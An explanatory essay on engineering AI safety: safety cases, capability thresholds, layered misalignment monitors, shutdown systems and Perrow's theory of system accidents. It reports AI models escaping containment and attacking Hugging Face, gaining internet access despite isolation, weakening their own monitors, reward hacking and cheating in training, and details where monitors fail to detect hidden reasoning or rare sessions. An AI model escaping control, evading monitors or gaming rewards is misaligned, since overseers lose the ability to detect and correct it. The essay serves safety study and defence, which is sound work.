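The test would require about 3 million sessions without a leak. At 10,000 sessions a day, it would take 300 days, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. Bloomfield and Rushby report that critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing for that at the same pace would take more than 800 years.

The argument therefore has to rest mainly on an understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI models, because training produces inner workings that are too opaque to understand in the necessary detail. They would instead surround the model with simpler guards and base the safety case on those. Some guards need AI themselves, for instance to recognize other vehicles on the road. These would have simpler guards of their own, and so on until the last guards use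 only conventional engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby place safety cases on a spectrum by how much "credit" they take for the AI's good behavior, and they prefer to take very little.

A safety case of this sort for the coding agent might claim that its machine holds no live passwords and that the network block allows connections only to listed destinations. The evidence would be password scan results, the block's configuration, and records of attempts to get data past it. The developers would not have to show that the model is honest or careful.

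Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The password scan may not recognize a new type of key. An administrator may have changed the network block since the engineers tested it. An internal service that the argument doesn't mention may have its own connection to the internet. The developers can rebut a defeater with evidence, change the system, or record it as a risk they accept.

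This is a useful way to look for the unforeseen, because reviewers can find a gap in the reasoning without predicting the accident it could cause. In the example, they only have to notice that nobody has shown where the internal service can connect. But it's hard to know when to stop looking. Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observes that the search has no standard structure, and sorts defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories. These should help reviewers remember past mistakes, but probably help less with new kinds. Bloomfield and Rushby had already made a systematic search for defeaters part of their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing conventional safety arguments work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

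### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies developing the most capable models use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI moved in this direction on September 29, 2026, with guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its results, and not the model's later use inside or outside the company. Their three pillars are alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

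Many of the recommendations address failures that OpenAI or others have already seen. Developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating. They should keep the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) away from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. They should also measure how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set a rate at which such recognition blocks further progress.

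OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a significant concession to critics of anticipation, because a safety case written for one level of capability may not cover new behavior at the next.

The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and explain why, which is an informal search for defeaters. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a training run. Mowshowitz thinks following the guidelines fully would be a large improvement, but he worries about their reliance on lists and doubts they would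 be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempt at misbehavior as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for a safety case, because a blocked attempt can disprove a claim about the model's alignment without harming anyone.

OpenAI has since put at least part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, but alignment matters more once the model gains wider access. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, OpenAI takes more credit for a model's good behavior as the model gains more ways to do damage, so it needs much better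 evidence of alignment at the later stages.

Some of that evidence may come from outside. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. One of them is Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

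1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide the relevant reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that it had attempted nothing. A reason to doubt the fourth claim would therefore also weaken the third, and probably the second.

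Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

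### Capability thresholds as conditional plans

Developers can't write a complete safety case for a model that does not exist yet, but they can decide in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. People can agree to such a plan even if they disagree about when or whether the capability will arrive.

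OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this approach to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

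OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest controls to Astra and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Many workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer environments. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the released model's protections against harmful cyber actions as significantly strengthened.

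The protections also inconvenience ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the protections may flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who connect their own software to the model, a flagged task stops.

Astra is a fairly good example of a conditional plan leading a company to act under uncertainty. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reflects much worse on thresholds. A different unreleased OpenAI model carried it out. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, its highest level, so the model that did this serious harm had not received that designation. Ability thresholds also leave out much of what makes a system dangerous, including which safeguards are on and what the model can access.

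### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that the company had to introduce as its models became more capable. Anthropic specified the first levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it did not know what models at those levels would be like. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not comply with the necessary safety procedures in time.

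In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) says the old version had some success, since it led the company to build its input and output classifiers, and the company activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But the company gave three reasons why the old version would not work as well at higher levels.

The thresholds were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty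 made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also cited a political climate opposed to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. It pointed to a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

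The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which Anthropic promises to grade itself on. It also adds Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke by changing its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Either way, a developer that can rewrite its plan may do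 so when following it becomes burdensome, which is when the plan matters most. The Carnegie Endowment raises the possibility that regulators could enforce such commitments, which would make them harder to drop.

### Reopening the argument when an assumption fails

Critics of anticipation can point to many assumptions that became outdated. Anthropic's old policy assumed that researchers could tell when a model crossed a threshold, and the company hoped that governments would have acted by the time models reached the highest thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the long-running model whose use the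 company paused in July failed in ways its existing tests had not captured. On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite OpenAI's network isolation, and the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Defenders reply that people should keep reviewing a safety case after they write it. They would attach a measurement to each important assumption and reconsider the argument when the measurement changes. Safety engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators.

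For the coding agent, one assumption is that its machine holds no live passwords. The indicator could be the number of live passwords a weekly scan finds, and the developers would reopen the case if it found any. Another assumption is that the reviewer catches most dangerous commands. The developers could plant harmless imitations of such commands in real sessions and reopen the case if the reviewer's miss rate rose above a limit set in advance. They would also reopen it whenever they changed the model, since evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

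OpenAI already tests containment in a similar way. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, break out of their environments, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests whether containment holds against current models rather than the ones engineers designed it for. OpenAI also turned what it learned from the July failures into new tests before restoring access to the long-running model.

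Indicators make the case for anticipation much stronger, because designers no longer have to be right about everything at the start. But designers still have to write down their assumptions, and people tend not to write down what they take for granted. The measurements can also mislead. A model that recognizes a planted command as a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which is one reason OpenAI wants to track whether models recognize tests.

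The indicator also has to change early enough for somebody to act before the harm happens. A weekly password scan could leave a live password exposed for almost seven days. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, are useful for slower changes, such as a gradual rise in biological knowledge, but a developer can release a new model well before the next report.

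## The case for monitoring, fallback and recovery

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and recovering from them. He accepted that anticipation works well for dangers that people understand. But he thought people often predict the wrong dangers, and that money spent on preventing those does little against the dangers that actually occur. He therefore favored building up resources that help in many kinds of trouble, such as knowledge, wealth and spare capacity.

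The developers of a coding agent might have to choose whether to spend a week on a filter for one type of malicious package or on reliable backups of the user's project. The filter is more useful if that type of package turns up. But the backups also help if the agent deletes the project by mistake or something happens that nobody considered.

A later field, resilience engineering, studies how people and organizations keep a system working when events go beyond their plans. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, counts anticipation among the four abilities this requires, along with responding, monitoring and learning. Nancy Leveson, whose accident model led to STPA, co-edited one of the field's founding books. Its researchers disagree with advocates of anticipation mostly about how much to rely on prediction.

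AI developers use similar reasoning to defend gradual deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for releasing increasingly capable models and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. This works only if somebody notices the mistakes at each step and can recover from them. Learning also has to start before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal tests, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

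### How monitors work

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* points out that an agent's actions can directly cause financial loss or the breakdown of a critical process. Monitoring therefore has to happen while the agent is acting.

Most monitoring starts with an activity log, which records the agent's commands, the files it opens and the connections it makes. A log doesn't raise alerts by itself, and it is unreliable if the agent can edit it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends keeping records where agents can't reach them, because agents have weakened their own monitors before. For the coding agent, the package registry's record of downloads would be safer than a file on the agent's machine.

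An action classifier scores what the agent does, over a whole session if necessary. Reading a file of passwords or connecting to a new website may each be part of the task, but doing one straight after the other should trigger an alert.

A chain-of-thought monitor examines the model's written reasoning. If the coding agent writes that it will install a package even though the user probably wouldn't want it, the monitor can raise an alert before the installation starts. This works only while models write down their reasoning in a form that monitors can interpret, which may not last.

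An anomaly detector compares each session with a record of ordinary ones and flags those that differ. Suppose the coding agent usually makes three or four outside connections when it installs a package. A session with 400 connections would trigger an alert even if nobody had foreseen what might cause so many.

A tripwire is something no legitimate task should touch, such as a fake password in a folder the agent has no reason to open. Any attempt to use the password triggers an alert. Designers don't have to predict why an agent would try to use it, but they do have to put it where a misbehaving agent would look.

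### Known misconduct and unusual behavior

Developers train many monitors on examples of known misconduct. These monitors can be accurate on similar cases but may miss misconduct that looks different. Their alerts are fairly easy to interpret because each one corresponds to something a person has described. Anomaly detectors don't need such descriptions, so they are a more natural defense against unforeseen failures.

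Most unusual behavior is harmless. A user who starts a new kind of project will look unusual, and so will nearly every user on the day the developer introduces a new model. Harmful behavior can also be common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. An anomaly detector that kept updating its baseline might have stopped flagging the cheating. A detector that checks one session at a time would also miss thousands of agents coming to depend on the same volunteer's charting package, because each installation would look ordinary.

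OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's four layers of monitoring, which use little computation at first and more on cases that look suspicious.

| Layer | What examines the activity | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
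| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, and code that the investigator runs in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records |

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. Training runs for its most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, and so does internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

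OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. How much this helps depends on how often the new behavior occurs. Suppose the probes always miss it, the reviewing model always recognizes it, and OpenAI samples whole sessions. After $n$ such sessions, the chance of having caught at least one is

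$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If reviewers check a random 5% of sessions, the chance that they see a problem at least once is 5% if it occurs in one session, about 50% if it occurs in 14, and 95% if it occurs in 59. Random sampling is a good way to discover a new behavior that many agents share, but it would probably miss a single disastrous session.

OpenAI has also tested the system on a known failure by replaying the recorded behavior from the July attack with its current monitors, which it had not run during the original evaluations. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test itself and has published no independent validation. It had also used findings from its investigation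 to improve how well the monitors detect the kinds of behavior involved. The replay is therefore good evidence that the monitors would catch a similar attack, but much weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a developer monitors 1 million sessions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alert is true is

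$$\frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The volume in this example is realistic for a large company. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of interactions with coding agents that OpenAI employees used.

If each alert takes 10 minutes to investigate, a day's alerts take about 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people. On any day, at least 12 of them will see no true alerts. Someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 99% of the time. People in this job would probably start to expect false alarms and investigate less carefully, much as Claude Code users came to approve nearly every permission prompt.

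Anthropic has had a related problem with the environments it uses to train models. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At the time, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

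For half the alerts to be true, the monitor in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 110 times lower than its current rate. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful sessions. Adding a second stage is often better. If a slower reviewer checks all 1,009 alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, people receive about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones, which one person could investigate in three hours. But the system then misses about two harmful sessions a day instead of one, and it will miss more if whatever causes errors in the first monitor tends to cause them in the second too.

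The extra stages also need computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation of the work it monitors, though this varies widely by type of work.

Tripwires avoid most of the base-rate problem, because harmless sessions almost never touch them. Harm that involves many sessions at once is also easier to find than the example suggests. If a hundred agents work together on something harmful, one true alert may expose all of them, provided the person who reads it looks beyond the session that triggered it.

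### Switching models, reducing permissions and rolling back

When a monitor flags something the coding agent is doing, the alert may be false. The mildest fallback is to switch to another model. When a classifier flags a request, routing software sends the conversation to a less capable model, which answers instead. A user whose request was harmless gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than a refusal. Because false alarms cause less trouble, the developer can make the classifier more sensitive.

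Switching models helps only if the second model is less likely to cause the harm in question. A model that can't find new security flaws is a sensible fallback for a suspicious hacking request but a poor one for the charting package, because even a weak model can install malicious code and may be less likely to notice it. Switching also doesn't undo anything the first model has already done.

Reducing an agent's permissions lets it keep working with fewer ways to cause damage. The coding agent might keep editing a copy of the project but lose the ability to install packages or connect to the internet until someone investigates. OpenAI did something similar across its research computers after the July attack. It first paused its most advanced models in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly quickly,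 then decided case by case which work could resume.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, is routine for ordinary software. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that disrupted ChatGPT's search feature for about 35 minutes before engineers reversed it. For the coding agent, rollback could mean restoring the last clean copy of the project and machine.

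Developers can also roll back a model's training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, since the model might otherwise have relearned them.

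This is a good example of a recovery that did not require anyone to predict the failure in detail. It worked because the behavior was visible, Anthropic had an earlier version to return to, and the model had not yet done any lasting harm. Rollback is much less useful once an agent has affected somebody else. For example, if a stranger has received a user's password, restoring the user's machine does not undo the leak.

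### Shutting down a model

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping models on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it covers every research job that generates output from a model and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
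2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends a termination request with that ID, and Control Room denies the job any further output.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code varies widely and changes often, while all jobs have to go through a much smaller number of engines. A cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero. The design is fail-safe because the engines deny every request if Control Room fails.

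CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after Control Room cuts off its model. A coding agent could then make no new decisions, but a program it had already started might continue to delete files or send data. Stopping the agent completely would also require stopping those programs and canceling the agent's passwords. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures for how often false alerts have stopped a job.

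Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends checking the shutdown system with a stand-down drill before giving agents access to any system. In the drill, an organization orders its agents to stop, then verifies that they have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. It also has to test agents as a team, because stopping one may leave others working on the same task.

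Designers also need to plan how a system will restart after a safeguard pauses it. OpenAI has described an outage that followed after a protective "circuit breaker" paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

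### Stopping before the harm is irreversible

Monitoring and fallback can prevent lasting harm only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms on the left are the times needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop it, and $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. All four clocks start when the failure starts or the previous step ends, so a very fast shutdown can't compensate for slow detection.

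OpenAI set time limits for part of this process in August 2026. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

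The most important part of OpenAI's rule is that responders pause the agent when they are unsure whether an alert is true. If they had to prove it first, they might spend hours gathering evidence while the agent continued. Pausing will interrupt some harmless work, but the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and a pause is usually easier to reverse than a break-in. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* observes that companies' safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's rule gives its own staff such a threshold, though it doesn't determine when a government should step in.

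If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, and Control Room then took 35 seconds, the agent would have just over an hour to act after the monitoring system first detected its behavior. It may also have had some time before that. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most advanced training runs and internal Codex sessions at least every 30 minutes, so the wait between checks could bring the total to about an hour and a half.

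In practice the response can be much faster. The Tribune reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. A response within an hour and a half would also have been quick enough for the July attack, which took days.

Some harms happen much faster. In the opinion column *Agentic AI*, Tewari repeats a security executive's account of AI agents that broke into an unnamed company, stole data and spread ransomware across its file system in 14 minutes. The company didn't notice for about four and a half hours. This account is second-hand and hard to check, but if the timing is right, even the response in September would have been too slow.

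OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would remove most of the delay from human decisions, but people would no longer filter out false alarms. The monitor in the base-rate example would stop about 1,000 harmless sessions a day. Automatic shutdown is therefore much more practical for tripwires and a few clear violations, such as an isolated machine connecting to the internet, than for anything that merely looks suspicious.

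Designers can also increase $T_{\text{harm}}$. They can keep deleted files for a month, delay large payments until the next day, or give the coding agent passwords that expire after an hour. Barriers help even if they eventually fail, because an agent that spends two hours getting past a network block gives the monitors two more hours to detect it. Recovery can also stop the damage from spreading after a breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company canceled and replaced the affected passwords and access tokens, and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

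These delays are less useful against an agent that gains control of resources its developer can't switch off. RAND warns that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. For example, a shutdown system that denies requests to OpenAI's own inference engines couldn't stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.

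### Whether detection is keeping up

In December 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a U.S. nonprofit, published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. In this view, containment depends on detection because people can't contain or control something they can't see.

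Several long delays support Verma's argument. The Mitiga executive writing for TechRadar notes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Tewari reports that AI agents entered the systems of Indian organizations during tests, and that none of those organizations detected the intrusions themselves. The developers discovered them only after reviewing their own records. In those cases, the logs helped show what had happened but did not help stop it.

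The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels that rise from isolated incidents to consistent patterns across different uses, then to widespread incidents or measurable harm, and then to a fundamental failure of control. A scale like this could help governments notice a gradual trend, but it would be too slow for a sudden failure, and undetected incidents would not raise the level.

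In September, before Verma's article, AI as Normal Technology published a more hopeful argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It is cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable agents, provided that companies and governments invest in research, turn existing techniques into usable tools, and make organizations adopt them.

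OpenAI's progress since July gives this argument some support. The company had no misalignment monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack. Within about three months, it was monitoring every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. But broader coverage is easier to show than the ability to recognize a new kind of failure, and nobody can count the incidents that every monitor missed.

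Blind tests would provide better evidence. Outsiders could design new forms of misconduct, keep them secret from the people who build the monitors, and measure how many the monitors catch and how quickly. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's monitors may provide some of that evidence.

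## The case that added safeguards can cause accidents

Every barrier, monitor and fallback is one more part that can break or interfere with the rest of the system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards to certain systems may create new kinds of accident by making those systems more complex. In 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

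### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory, which he developed after the accident at Three Mile Island, rests on two properties of a system. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, with little slack to absorb it. AHRQ PSNet, a U.S. government site on patient safety, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it starts.

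Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give an example of each combination:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

A university is complicated, but if a professor can't teach, somebody else can take the class. On a railway, one stopped train soon delays the trains behind it, but the staff can usually see why. A nuclear plant has both problems, so its operators may not have enough time to work out what is happening. Perrow thought this combination put impossible demands on an organization, because complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires rehearsed responses under central control.

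The accident at Three Mile Island began when the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but somebody had left two valves closed, which blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency cooling also started automatically, but the operators turned it down because an instrument reading led them to think the reactor had too much water. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak.

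The backup pumps, the relief valve and the emergency cooling were all safeguards. Each fault was minor, but together they caused the operators to misjudge the reactor's condition while the core was losing coolant. Dulac and colleagues point out that the operators were following their training.

Perrow called this a system accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a guide to Perrow's book, the difference is whether the designers anticipated how the failures would interact. If they knew a pipe could burst and flood a room, the flood is a component failure accident, however bad it is.

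### Inevitable but rare

By "normal", Perrow did not mean frequent. He compared these accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

The argument that such accidents are inevitable depends partly on the number of ways parts can combine. Up to eight barriers may stand between a coding agent's user and harm to an outsider. Eight barriers can form 247 groups of two or more, and a ninth raises the number to 502. Most of these groups will never cause trouble, but designers can't test them all, especially since the timing and order of events also matter.

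The other part of the argument is that people run these systems for a long time. Suppose a harmful combination occurs in 1 session in 10 million, and a company runs 1 million sessions a day. The chance of at least one accident in 30 days is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{30{,}000{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

The company should expect this accident within weeks, even though a typical user would never see it. The calculation assumes that nobody finds and fixes the flaw first, and Perrow's critics think he is too quick to dismiss that possibility.

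### Three ways redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) asked whether more guards might make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen, all of which can also occur with other kinds of safeguards.

An added safeguard may harm the system through an interaction nobody noticed. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues write that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but its owners repaired it and ran it again in the early 1970s. Adding a security guard can do harm in a similar way, because each new guard is another person who might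 help thieves.

This changes the arithmetic of stacking. Suppose each safeguard independently misses a given harm with probability $m$, and has a small probability $q$ of causing a comparable harm itself. With $n$ safeguards, the chance of harm is roughly

$$P \approx m^n + nq$$

As designers add safeguards, the first term shrinks and the second grows. If $m$ is 1 in 10 and $q$ is 1 in 1,000, two safeguards give a 1.2% chance of harm and three give 0.4%. A fourth raises the chance slightly, to 0.41%. Ten give about 1%, whereas the multiplication rule alone would give 1 in 10 billion. Nobody has good estimates of $q$ for AI safeguards, so developers can't use this calculation to decide how many to add. But even a small $q$ can matter more than $m$ once there are several safeguards.

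Redundancy can also make people less careful because they rely on one another to check. In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two U.S. Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot, who was supposed to confirm what the first had seen, couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

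In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) thinks this concern applies to almost any decision about how many people to give a safety-critical task. It applies less directly to software. Adding an input classifier doesn't change how an output classifier works, but the engineers who set the output classifier's threshold might accept more misses because the input classifier is there.

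Finally, people who feel protected may take bigger risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, a primary and a secondary O-ring, to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in its booster rocket. Dulac and colleagues report that the decision to launch in cold weather in 1986 rested partly on confidence that the secondary seal would hold if the primary one failed. But the primary seal's failure led the secondary to fail too, and the shuttle broke apart. Similarly, a developer with a strong sandbox might feel able to run a more dangerous test inside it.

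Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system on a computer and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about a shared fault. This is useful evidence that the reasoning is sound, but a simulation can't show how often real organizations have made themselves worse off by adding too many safeguards.

### Whether AI systems are tightly coupled

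Bianchi and colleagues applied Perrow's framework to AI shortly before coding agents became common. They had no doubt that AI was complex. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and programmers could check each result before errors spread. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, without those checkpoints.

Bianchi and colleagues did not consider the AI of the time tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another, but they expected this to change. They added two properties to Perrow's framework, availability and incompleteness. AI is more available because far more people can run a model than can build a reactor. It is incomplete because developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in new settings. They concluded that a normal accident involving AI would eventually happen, though they did not expect fatal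 risks soon.

AI products have since become more tightly coupled. A coding agent turns a model's output into commands, often without waiting for a person, and other models review those commands or grade the agent during training. Bianchi and colleagues had suggested confirmation screens to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car's controls. But users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission prompts, so a confirmation screen may delay an action without providing much of a check.

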